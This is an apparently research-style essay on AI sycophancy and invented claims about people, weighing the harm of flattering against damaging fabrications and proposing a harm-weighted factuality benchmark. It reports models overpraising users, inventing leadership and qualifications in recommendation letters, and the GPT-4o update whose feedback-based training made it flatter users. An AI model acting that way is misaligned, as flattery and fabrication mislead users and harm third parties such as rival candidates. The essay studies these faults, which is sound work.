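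The four labels don't distinguish flattering claims from damaging ones. "You mentor junior colleagues" and "you quarrel with your colleagues" would both count as fabricated if the remarks supported neither.

The tasks give some indication of whether the fabrications flatter or damage the user, though. In the letters of recommendation, 40.4% of claims were fabricated and another 7.8% were stereotypes. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the genre, because a reference has to list achievements and three casual remarks supply hardly any. The models filled the gap with phrases such as "demonstrated exceptional leadership". The prompt also ended with "Make it convincing", which probably encouraged fabrication. The letters contained 26,885 claims, so about 10,900 were fabricated, and most of those presumably flatter the user.

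The question about stress is more likely to produce unflattering inventions, such as that the user is disorganised or can't say no. About 40% of the claims in those answers were over-inference. A single figure for how often inventions are flattering or unflattering across all six tasks would therefore depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Separate figures for each task would be more useful, and the judge could produce them by relabelling the existing claims.

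Models over-infer far less when they don't have to produce a finished piece of writing. When the researchers asked them only to list what they could infer from the three remarks, the judge faulted 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers. The same model that lists inferences carefully may still put invented leadership into a letter, where an employer would read it as fact.

Stored memories could make this worse, because a model may later treat a stored guess as evidence. In a small pilot, models updated a profile of the user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles averaged 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125 after the eighth, and it removed only 0.4% of them per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" for one persona even after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The totals are weak evidence about real products, because the pilot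 had only two personas and the researchers told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. That instruction allowed corrections, but the researchers found no case where a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it.

Models can invent misfortunes as well as flattering details about a user's life. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, a woman gave chatbots a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, and had them write a year of first-person anecdotes about her life. Some of the recurring falsehoods made her life grander, such as ocean voyages and a keynote speech in Antarctica. Others were misfortunes, including chemotherapy and a car accident in adulthood.

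An accident or illness seldom lowers anyone's standing, so inventing one is not a damaging fabrication in the sense used here. In an inspirational book, it may even flatter the subject, who recovers and learns something. None of the recurring falsehoods listed in the audit involves wrongdoing by her.

Giving a model more facts helped only a little. The researcher had GPT-5.4 write new entries for a sample of 60 days, once from the original inputs and once with extracts from the woman's own writing and an instruction to use only what the extracts supported. The main scene failed verification in 100% of the first set of entries and 83.3% of the second.

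### When the user submits work

Models gave people generous ratings based on their writing well before most models had memory. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, gave GPT-3.5 four letters by each of 155 Czech people, asked it to rate the writers' personalities, and compared its ratings with the writers' own.

GPT-3.5 tended to give the more socially desirable score. Of the 168 letters from people who rated themselves low in extraversion, it rated at most 13 as low with any prompt wording, while one human reader rated 57 as low. Derner and colleagues report this "positivity bias" for all five traits, but the evidence for openness to experience is weaker, since three of their four prompts produced average scores below the writers' own.

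They suggest that the model may have been pandering to the user. But the prompts asked about "the author" of each letter without saying that the author was the user, so a general tendency to describe people favourably would explain the results equally well.

Later research measures praise of the user directly. This is harder than counting compliments, because "Great work!" suits a child who has solved a simple sum but sounds odd when the user is an engineer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, handle this by comparing the praise in a reply with the praise that the situation warrants. Their score has three steps:

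1. A model finds each sentence that praises the user and rates its intensity from 0 to 1. It also records the target t of the praise: the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). The intensities for each target add up to the observed praise, P_t.
2. The warranted praise, W_t, depends on the quality of the user's contribution, V, and the quality one would expect from that user, E, both between 0 and 1. The formula is W_t = α_t × σ(b_t + c_t × (V − E)). Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, α_t is the most praise that can be warranted, and b_t and c_t control how quickly W_t approaches that maximum.
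3. The excess is X_t = max(0, P_t − W_t). The final score adds up the excess for the three targets, after multiplying each by a weight.

Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve the sum, so V is 1 for each. If E is 0.2 for the child and 0.95 for the engineer, the child beats expectations by 0.8 and the engineer by only 0.05. The same compliment may be warranted for the child and excessive for the engineer.

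Two of the researchers judged whether the praise in 1,000 replies was excessive, then set the formula's constants by fitting it to some of those judgements. On replies held back for testing, the score ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.4 when it judged the replies with access to the whole conversation. Two veteran schoolteachers who knew nothing about the method agreed only moderately with the researchers, so people differ about where warmth becomes flattery.

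Vennemeyer and colleagues then scored four models on mathematics, chemistry, economics, moral reasoning and vague statements that only sound profound. Half the prompts contained only the user's contribution, and the other half added "What do you think?"

| Model | Replies with excessive praise | Contribution only | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
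| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

For three of the models, the overall rate is the average of the two conditions. For GPT-5.4, that average is about 11%, but the reported overall rate is 15.1%, and the paper does not explain the difference. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraises more often, though both do so much less often than the other two models.

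Subject matter affected the rate of excessive praise more than the choice of model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its replies on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%. When people did the judging, Claude's rates were 29.6% for moral reasoning and 5.7% for chemistry, a narrower but still large gap. The chemistry questions had right answers, which probably makes it harder to call a poor response impressive.

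Most of the excess praise was for the user's output, and usually exaggerated how insightful it was. One persona, a teacher, submitted the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance," and Claude said it had "a poetic, contemplative quality". Like most of Grok's praise of Elon Musk, this is an inflated judgement rather than an invented fact.

Some praise comes close to fabrication. Claude told another persona, a therapist with a shallow argument about the morality of being a physician, that most people would not arrive at such an answer naturally. The model had no evidence for this claim about other people. Praise of the user's ability was excessive in 5.6% to 12.1% of replies, and such praise could also become a false claim about the user if it credits them with expertise they lack.

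The score ignores replies that contain too little praise, so it can't show whether models err towards praise overall. A model that unfairly dismissed every good essay would get a perfect score. The study's averages suggest that underpraise may be common too. GPT-5.4's praise averaged 0.43 for the contributions that deserved least, where 0.04 was warranted, and 1.87 for those that deserved most, where 8.12 was warranted. If the fitted scale is right, the model gave poor work too much praise and the best work too little.

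### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, and ChatGPT began uncritically praising virtually any idea, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make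 sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the kind of user feedback that OpenAI thinks caused the problem.

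OpenAI's explanation is plausible and supports the idea that training on users' reactions encourages flattery, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment. OpenAI called it an early assessment, the update combined several changes, and OpenAI gave no results for a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI did not report in either post whether the updated model also invented more facts about users, such as qualifications they did not have.

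### Whether praise and agreement are the same fault

The update made ChatGPT both more flattering and more agreeable, and people often call both faults sycophancy. But a model can compliment a user while correcting them, or accept a false claim without complimenting them. If one internal mechanism produced both faults, stopping a model from agreeing with false claims should also make it flatter less.

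Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this on several open models in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions in which the user proposed an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and the reply either did or did not contain lavish praise. They studied three behaviours, which were praising the user, agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one. For each, they averaged the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, separately for examples with and without the behaviour. They then subtracted one average from the other to get a "direction" for that behaviour.

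The researchers then added each direction to a model's activations as it wrote. In Qwen3 30B, the praise direction changed the rate of praise by an average of 9.3 percentage points, while its largest effect on either kind of agreement averaged 0.4 points. The direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points, and its largest side effect was 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points but also changed agreement by up to 7.9 points.

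This is good evidence that models can praise and agree through different internal mechanisms. The evidence is stronger for agreement, which the researchers also checked on more natural conversations. They learned the praise direction from compliments they had added to replies, such as "You are fantastic", and real flattery is often subtler.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people across three studies read conversations with a chatbot and rated its behaviour. Their ratings fell into three related groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (which includes excessive flattery) and excitement. This suggests that readers can tell a chatbot that flatters from one that only agrees.

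A model that scores low on a test of agreement may therefore still overpraise its users. Inventing facts about them may be another separate fault. A model could learn to call an essay ordinary and still write a reference that credits the essay's writer with a promotion that never happened. These experiments did not examine such inventions, so we don't know whether reducing flattery would reduce them.

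### A test that swaps the user and the third person

The most direct way to test whether models favour their users would be to ask them about the same person twice, once as "Who is Winifred Oakshaw?" and once as "I am Winifred Oakshaw. Who am I?" No published study appears to have made this comparison.

One related result suggests the difference might be small. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that when a conversation mentions people's traits, models internally represent users' descriptions of themselves in mostly the same way as descriptions of other people. But those traits came from the conversation, whereas answering Oakshaw's question requires facts the model may not have. A model could also represent both subjects alike and still write more kindly to one of them.

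A good test would start with a few hundred volunteers, from well known to obscure, who could check claims about their own lives. Each question would go to a model in a new conversation, with memory and web search turned off. The test would also need a third version of the question, such as "My colleague is Winifred Oakshaw. Who is she?" The model would learn from both this and the first-person version that Oakshaw is a real person the user knows about. If only the first-person version produced extra medals, the likely reason would be that she was the user.

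Before checking the answers, researchers should change every "you" to "she" so that the people labelling claims as flattering or damaging can't tell which question produced them. The results should include the number of errors and the conditional error rate for each type of claim, and how often the model abstained.

Abstentions could easily make a comparison of totals misleading. Suppose a model answers 200 of 300 questions about other people and invents 60 compliments, but answers only 100 of the 300 first-person versions and invents 45. The total falls, but false compliments per answer rise from 0.30 to 0.45. Comparing these rates may also be unfair, because the 100 people the model described to themselves may be better known than the rest. The safest comparison uses only the people it described in both versions.

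False accusations would be harder to study, because they are probably much rarer. If one answer in 100 contained one, ten answers for each of 300 people would yield about 30 accusations. If the first-person version yielded only 15, the difference would be barely distinguishable from chance, and even less convincing if the accusations clustered around a few people. Testers could get more data from leading questions, such as "Was I convicted of rigging a tender?" and "Was Oakshaw convicted of rigging a tender?", but they should report those results separately from the answers to open questions.

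As in the comparison of training stages, more invented medals when users ask about themselves would suggest that training rewards pleasing the user, while fewer invented crimes would suggest caution about accusing someone to their face. Fewer invented crimes alone would still give users a more favourable account of themselves than other people get.

MirageBench would be easy to adapt in the same way. Its prompts present the three remarks as facts about the user, so researchers could present them as facts about the user's colleague instead and ask for the same letter of recommendation. If the letters contained just as much invented leadership, the conventions of recommendation letters would explain it better than a tendency to please the user.

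## How much harm each kind of error does

A model that invents many more medals than criminal convictions may still do most of its harm through the convictions, depending on how much harm each error does. That is hard to observe, but psychologists have measured part of it: how far a false claim changes people's opinion of someone, and how much of that change remains after a correction.

### How readers react to good and bad claims

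When people form an impression of someone, they tend to give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour, which psychologists call negativity bias. *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018) cites decades of research on it, including reviews by Skowronski and Carlston (1989) and Baumeister and colleagues (2001). The usual explanation is that bad people often behave well, but good people rarely behave badly. A reader would therefore learn much more about Winifred Oakshaw's honesty from hearing that she rigged a tender than from hearing that she gives to charity, since dishonest people give to charity too.

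For ability, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. Good engineers sometimes work on failed projects, but poor ones seldom win national medals, so a medal is more informative than a failure. The percentages below are invented. The last column is the first percentage divided by the second. A reader who believes the claim should multiply the odds of the conclusion by this number.

| Claim about an engineer | Conclusion it supports | How often the claim is true if the conclusion is true | How often if it is false | Effect on the odds |
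|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fraud conviction | Dishonest | 10% | 0.5% | × 20 |
| Gives to charity | Honest | 60% | 50% | × 1.2 |
| Won a national medal | Outstanding at the job | 4% | 0.1% | × 40 |
| Worked on a failed project | Not outstanding | 30% | 20% | × 1.5 |

If someone reasons like this, an invented medal would badly mislead them about Oakshaw's skill, while an invented failure would hardly mislead them. Most of the flattering errors in Martin Monperrus's test concerned professional achievements, such as grants and software. Negativity bias is therefore a good reason to give extra weight to invented crimes, but a poor reason to give it to every unflattering claim about someone's work.

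Siegel and colleagues also found that people hold bad impressions of others less firmly than good ones. In six studies with between 38 and 364 participants, people predicted the choices of characters who could earn money by giving someone else painful electric shocks. The "bad" character required about £0.43 per shock and the "good" one about £2.40. Participants could easily tell which was worse, but they were less certain about the bad character and changed their minds about him more readily. There was no such difference when people judged good and bad basketball players.

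In the largest study, the characters' behaviour changed partway through. Participants revised their ratings by an average of 19.0 points for characters who had started out bad and 14.9 for those who had started out good. But they also revised their ratings by 22.1 points when behaviour got worse and only 11.5 when it improved, so the negativity bias remained. Todorov (2018), in *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, notes that a single immoral act is often enough for us to condemn someone, yet we leave ourselves more room to reconsider.

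This is only modest comfort for someone a chatbot has accused. Siegel and colleagues point out that their characters' wrongdoing was fairly mild, and that the results may not extend to assault or murder. Their participants also had to keep watching the bad character. A council that believes Oakshaw rigged a tender can hire someone else, and it never sees the honest work that might have changed its mind. In one of the studies, 163 participants could entrust money to the characters, and they gave the bad one less than half as much as the good one.

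### Accusations after a correction

False claims can keep influencing people who know they are false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with mock social media posts about fictional politicians. Participants read an accusation of misconduct followed by a factual refutation for some candidates, and two neutral posts for others.

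The 437 people in the first experiment and the 517 in the second gave lower ratings to candidates when accusations against them had been refuted. Immediately afterwards, the effect was about half a standard deviation of its variation between participants (0.56 and 0.50). It fell to about 0.27 within half an hour and was still 0.27 among the 402 people who returned two days later. It also persisted when the researchers counted only cases where participants correctly recognised which posts they had seen, so forgetting the refutation doesn't seem to explain it.

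Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, found in three experiments that false claims had lingering effects even when they were corrected immediately. *Wrong, But Still Right*, an article in the builders' trade magazine *Pro Remodeler*, describes a series of experiments in which 905 people read one of three versions of a story about a fictional candidate. One version said he had been accused of taking donations from a convicted felon, and another added that the accusation was false. Readers of the corrected version were as negative about him as those who saw no correction.

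Thorson's earlier dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways this can happen. The accusation may leave a stronger feeling than the correction does. Or people may accept that the accusation was false but reason that other bad things about the candidate are more likely to be true.

Experiments about people who aren't politicians have had less consistent results. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, each with about 300 participants, who read a series of statements about a man named John. Most were dull, such as that he sang in the car, but one accused him of something bad. Some participants later read a retraction, and a control group never saw the accusation.

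| Accusation against John | Drop in likability without a retraction | Drop remaining after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 (could be chance) |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree | 0.69 | None |

Only the dog-kicking accusation left statistically clear damage, about a fifth of the original amount. The same fraction remained after the accusation of an affair, but that experiment was too small to rule out chance. Combining all three experiments gave no conclusive result. Mickelberg and colleagues think a real effect may exist but be too small for studies of this size to detect reliably.

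They also suggest that an accusation may be harder to dispel when it fits what people already believe about the accused person's group. Many people expect politicians to be corrupt, but nobody had particular expectations of John. If so, a retracted claim about a bribe would do more lasting damage to a property developer than to a piano teacher.

Ratings may miss some of the impression that remains after a correction. *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes research in which participants immediately reversed their stated opinions of two groups after learning new information, but their spontaneous reactions barely changed. Retractions may also be harder to process than other evidence. In experiments that were not about reputations, *Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) found that people changed their beliefs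 less after a retraction than after equally informative new evidence, and took longer to respond.

### Praise after a correction

Corrections seem to undo praise more fully than they undo damaging claims. Guillory and Geraci (2015), in *The Persistence of Erroneous Information in Memory*, had people read statements about a fictional politician, then corrected one that was positive, negative or neutral. Corrections reduced people's reliance on all three kinds, but people relied most on the negative statements, whether or not they had been corrected. According to a summary by van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID-19*, corrections almost eliminated reliance on the positive and neutral claims but only halved it for the negative ones.

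Praise can leave its subject worse off once people learn it was false. In *Beliefs Don't Always Persevere*, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) told some students that a fictional state senator, Michael Davis, had sponsored a bill to give qualifying students free tuition, and told others that he had blocked it. A correction then explained that the newspaper had confused him with another senator, Harold Davis. In the second of their three experiments, 323 students rated Michael from 0 to 10 at each stage, and half of them also rated Harold.

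| False story about Michael | Did students also rate Harold? | Before the story | After the story | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He blocked the bill | No | 6.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| He blocked the bill | Yes | 6.6 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| He sponsored the bill | No | 6.6 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| He sponsored the bill | Yes | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.3 |

When students rated only Michael, the corrected criticism lowered his rating by half a point and the corrected praise lowered it by 1.3 points. Cobb and colleagues think people overestimate how much the praise had influenced them and adjust too far. The students may instead have been disappointed in Michael for not sponsoring the bill. The researchers tested this with 997 more students and found that telling some of them he had not yet been in the legislature when the bill passed made no detectable difference.

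Van Huijstee and colleagues found a similar pattern for a fictional hospital. In their first study, 403 people read either that it had won an award for its COVID-19 recovery rates or that it had the highest death rates in Western Europe, and about half then saw a correction. The corrected bad news still lowered people's expectations of the quality of care by 0.88 points on a scale from −5 to 5, and the corrected award also lowered them, by 0.58. A second study with 437 people gave the same overall result.

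The corrections in the first study worked about equally well on both stories. The bad news had a larger effect after correction because its initial effect was larger, which suggests that accusations may not be especially hard to correct. The subject was a hospital, though, and people may be quicker or slower to forgive a person for a newspaper's mistake.

These results complicate the earlier argument that Oakshaw could easily disown an invented medal. People would probably believe her, but some might also think less of her, even if the mistake was entirely the chatbot's. Michael had done nothing wrong either, and the newspaper had taken the blame.

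For most chatbot errors, though, the effect before any correction matters more. Participants in these experiments who received a correction usually read it within minutes of the false claim. A council officer who asks a chatbot about Oakshaw will probably never see a correction, so it makes little difference whether one would have removed all of the damage or only four-fifths of it.

### What flattery does to users

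Users who ask about themselves can usually recognise an invented fact. Oakshaw knows whether she won a medal, so a chatbot is unlikely to persuade her that she did. She has a harder time checking whether her footbridge design deserves the chatbot's praise. Any harm to her judgement therefore probably comes more from exaggerated praise than from fabrication, except where the praise rests on a false comparison with other people that she can't check.

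Flattery may still affect the engineer when she sees through it. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research in which praise from computers affected people's mood, trust and evaluations even when they recognised it as insincere. They also cite psychological studies that link excessive praise to less resilience after failure and to a sense of self-worth that depends on success. Some of the best-known of those studies were of adults praising children, so they are indirect evidence about an engineer and a chatbot. Other studies in the same review found that praise can make people more motivated and persistent.

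Agreement can distort a user's self-assessment even without praise. If a chatbot wrongly confirms Oakshaw's load calculation, she may become too confident in her engineering. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites earlier work linking uncritical validation by chatbots to people overestimating their own abilities. But a chatbot that validates everything usually both praises and agrees. Separating the two effects would require an experiment with four chatbots (praise only, false agreement only, both, and neither) that compares users' ratings of their own work with an independent grade.

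Noshin and colleagues also studied how users notice flattery. They searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that 54,014 users wrote in the second half of 2025. Some users became suspicious because nearly every answer opened with a compliment. Others tested the chatbot by proposing bad business ideas, pretending to be somebody else, or giving the same prompt to a rival model.

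About 0.26% of the users, or roughly 140 people, worried that the flattery was giving people an inflated view of themselves. That figure doesn't measure how often flattery has this effect or how often users notice it, because the researchers estimated it by matching words and had searched for people who were already discussing the subject. A user who believed every compliment would have had little reason to join in, so the people whom flattery misleads most are the least likely to report it, as with invented medals.

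Many of those who did notice found the compliments merely irritating. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation wanted affirmation, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing it altogether could be a mistake. A tester could reasonably treat a kind remark to a grieving person as harmless but penalise the same warmth about a flawed bridge design.

### What false credit costs other people

Cobb and colleagues' first experiment, with 253 students, included a situation much like Daniel Marsh's. Students who had read only the biographies of Michael and Harold gave each man an average rating of 6.6. Among students who read the false story crediting Michael with paying the tuition bill, Michael's rating rose to 7.1 and Harold's fell to 6.0, although the story said nothing bad about Harold.

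Harold therefore lost about as much as Michael gained. A correction raised Harold's rating to 7.0, which was not statistically distinguishable from his starting rating. Marsh would be less likely to get a correction, because he has no way of knowing that Oakshaw's medal needs one.

The same thing could happen in hiring. Cobb and colleagues cite studies in which job applicants got lower ratings if they were interviewed after a strong candidate. An invented award could make an ordinary candidate look strong, and so hurt whoever the employer interviews next.

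However, a lower rating may not lead to a lost job. The eventual harm can be large, as court cases such as the one over the addicted anaesthetist show, but most employers who are taken in by a false credential will lose far less, and some will lose nothing because the person turns out to be good at the job.

### Why these results don't give a ratio

The students' ratings of Michael Davis seem to offer a way to calculate how much more a damaging error should count. The stories about sponsoring and blocking the bill are nearly mirror images. When students rated only Michael, the unfavourable story moved his rating by 2.0 points and the favourable one by 0.9, a ratio of about 2.2. When they also rated Harold, the changes were 2.7 and 0.7, a ratio of about 3.9.

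Adding one question to the survey nearly doubled the ratio. The ratio would probably change again with different stories, such as ones about committing a crime or holding a medical degree rather than blocking or sponsoring a bill. The scale also allows the unfavourable story a larger effect, because a rating of 6.6 out of 10 can fall further than it can rise.

Even a stable ratio would describe only changes in opinion, while the harm depends on what people then decide. Suppose a council rates Marsh at 7.0 and Oakshaw at 6.6, and hires whichever engineer it rates higher. If a model invents a medal that raises Oakshaw's rating by 0.9 points, Marsh loses the contract. He also loses it if the model invents an accusation that lowers his rating by 2.0 points, although this changes the council's opinion more than twice as much. If Marsh had started at 8.0, only the accusation would have lost him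 the contract. False praise therefore does more harm, relative to false accusations, when the contest is close.

In the experiments on readers, researchers, not chatbots, wrote the false statements and presented them as news stories, social media posts or remarks by acquaintances. People might trust a chatbot less than a newspaper because they know it makes mistakes, or they might trust it more because it seems to have no grudge against anyone.

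In a more useful experiment, people who hire engineers would choose between pairs of applicants, each with a summary written by a chatbot. Each summary would contain an invented medal, an invented degree, an invented conviction, or no errors. The researchers could then count how often each error changed the choice, and who lost the job because of it. That would give a ratio for one kind of decision. The choice of a surgeon would need a separate experiment, because there a false credential mainly harms the patient who is choosing.

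## How a factuality test could weight errors by harm

Nobody has measured a general ratio between the harm of a false accusation and the harm of a false compliment, so the builders of a harm-weighted test have to choose one. Readers can judge that choice if the testers explain it and publish the counts behind the score. The design below keeps FActScore's claim-by-claim method but scores false claims differently.

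### Sampling people and checking facts

The testers would start with several hundred people, from the famous to the entirely private. The group should span several occupations, since models probably invent different things about a politician and a chemist. Private people would have to consent. Monperrus's test of his own biography shows how this can work on a small scale, though he has no known namesakes whose lives a model might confuse with his. For volunteers with common names, testers could add an employer or home town to the question.

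Volunteers need to know that a model might accuse them of something terrible, as ChatGPT did with Arve Hjalmar Holmen, and that reading the accusation could be distressing even in an experiment. They also need to know that the testers would be giving their names to AI companies. The testers should never publish an invented accusation next to a real name.

Testers would ask each model the same question about each person several times, always in a new conversation. They would record refusals separately and split the other answers into atomic claims.

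When a test weights errors by harm, splitting sentences into atomic claims can overstate the harm of a single invention. Suppose a model falsely writes that a Leeds court convicted Winifred Oakshaw of rigging a tender in 2009 and jailed her for two years. That sentence contains four or five atomic claims, and if each had the weight of an accusation, the invention would count four or five times. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), a test of models that play patients in mental health interviews, handles a similar problem by counting only the most severe error of each kind in a reply. A biography test could group all the claims that depend on one invented event and score the group once.

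Volunteers can check most claims about themselves, but they aren't neutral. Someone might deny a real conviction or leave a flattering, made-up promotion uncorrected. Testers should ask for proof of qualifications and, with permission, search court records for any alleged crime.

Volunteers also can't show how reliable a model's accusations are. If none of them has a criminal record, every conviction a model attributes to them is false, so any model that makes that accusation has a conditional error rate of 100% on it. Estimating the rate properly requires subjects with documented convictions, most of whom would probably be public figures.

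Models can do some of the checking. Monperrus gave five of them a list of every error he had found in any biography and asked which appeared in each text. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.93 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini scored 0.29. But this method finds only errors already on the list, so a person would still have to spot each new one.

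### Labelling direction and consequence

Each false claim would get two labels, one for whether it flatters or damages the person and one for how much harm it could cause, so that testers don't treat every damaging error as serious and every flattering one as trivial.

Testers could use German criminal law as a starting point for labelling errors as flattering or damaging. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which covers the automatic detection of defamatory offences, turns the law into questions about whether a statement has an identifiable target, whether it alleges a shortcoming that could reduce the target's social standing, and whether it is a factual claim that a court could find true or untrue, or mainly a value judgement. Testers could ask the same questions about each claim in a biography and add one about whether the claim credits the person with something that could raise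 their standing. The question about value judgements would also exclude remarks such as "a brilliant engineer", which no record can confirm or refute.

The consequence label should reflect the factors in the expected-harm formula, with the same number of readers assumed for every subject. A panel could decide once how serious an invented medical qualification is, and labellers would then only have to recognise that type of error.

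### A worked example

Two hypothetical models, C and D, each make 2,000 claims about the same people. C makes 198 harmless errors and 2 false accusations, so 10% of its claims are wrong. D makes 130 harmless errors and 10 false accusations, so 7% of its claims are wrong, and it scores higher than C on plain accuracy.

Now suppose each harmless error counts as 1 and each accusation as w. The weighted totals, where lower is better, are:

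- C: 198 + 2w
- D: 130 + 10w

C scores better than D when 198 + 2w is less than 130 + 10w, or when w is greater than 8.5. Someone who thinks a false accusation is five times as bad as a wrong birth year should prefer D, and someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad should prefer C.

The weight of 1 for a harmless error is also a choice. If harmless errors had a weight of 0, C would win no matter how small the weight for an accusation was. But a wrong birth year still misinforms the person who asked for it, so a small weight seems more reasonable than none.

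So far, "harmless" has covered everything except accusations. Suppose a closer look shows that 12 of C's supposedly harmless errors are invented professional qualifications, compared with 3 of D's. Published results could then look like this:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral errors | 100 | 70 |
| Trivial flattering errors | 86 | 57 |
| Invented qualifications (flattering) | 12 | 3 |
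| False accusations (damaging) | 2 | 10 |
| **All errors, unweighted** | **200** | **140** |
| Total if accusations count 20 and other errors 1 | 238 | 330 |
| Total if accusations and invented qualifications count 20 | 466 | 387 |

Giving accusations a weight of 20 puts C ahead, but giving invented qualifications the same weight puts D ahead again. If the two kinds of error are weighted equally, D wins whatever the weight, because it has 13 of these serious errors to C's 14 and fewer other errors. If an invented qualification has half the weight of an accusation, C wins only when the accusation weight is above about 17. A test that gave extra weight only to damaging errors would miss C's main weakness, which is inventing qualifications.

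The testers should also publish how many true flattering claims and true damaging claims the answers contain, so that readers can calculate what share of each kind is false. Weighted totals are easiest to compare per answer, because dividing by the number of claims would reward models for padding their answers.

Heavy weights also make a comparison less certain, because the result depends on a few rare errors. When only accusations have a weight of 20, C leads by 92 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −48 to 232, so the lead could easily be due to chance. D's lead of 60 errors in the unweighted count is much more certain, with an interval from about 24 to 96. The test would need nearly five times as many claims to have an 80% chance of confirming a weighted lead as large as C's.

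The true uncertainty is probably greater, because errors about the same person are related. A model that confuses Oakshaw with a criminal may make several false accusations at once. Testers should therefore calculate the intervals by resampling whole people instead of single claims. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), which tests answers about building rules, reports that some of its earlier intervals were too narrow because they were calculated by resampling individual records instead of whole questions.

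### Where existing tests got their weights

The closest precedent is the medical benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It uses 100 cases based on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variations. For each case, three physicians rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could do severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, and 7 and 3 mild harm.

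NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave stable rankings of models. They tried many sets of weights and compared the ranking under each set with the rankings under slightly different sets. They then took the lowest weights at which the agreement reached 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings.

A stable ranking is useful, because nobody can defend a weight of 24 over 23. But stability doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. In the example above, C and D keep the same order at every accusation weight from 9 to a million and the reverse order at every weight from 1 to 8, so a tester can't use stability to choose between those ranges.

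Translation researchers faced the same choice earlier. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark translation errors as major or minor. The researchers gave minor errors a weight of 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones, and settled on 5 as the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. They measured stability by resampling the data, whereas Wu and colleagues varied the weights.

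Freitag and colleagues also dropped a third grade, "critical", because they expected raters to disagree about which errors were major and which were critical. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) kept that grade and compared four sets of weights on repeated samples. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 gave the most consistent rankings, but the average correlation between samples was only 0.27, compared with about 0.05 for the other three sets.

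Some tests use much milder weights. *Beyond Facts* (2025), which measures whether an answer meets every condition in a question, gives mandatory conditions a weight of 3, important ones 2 and optional ones 1. The researchers chose these numbers by intuition, partly to offset how often each kind appears, and then examined how different weights affected the score's correlation with human judgements. The building-rules test also uses 3, 2 and 1, giving 3 to questions about life safety. Such mild weights let testers say that they consider harm, but they don't change the results much. In the building-rules test, they raised the error rate by only about 4% on average, and could hardly have raised it by more than 17% even if all the errors had fallen on the most serious questions.

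Applying these researchers' weights to a false accusation shows how much the choice of weight matters, although none of them were thinking about reputations. Every other error in this table counts as 1.

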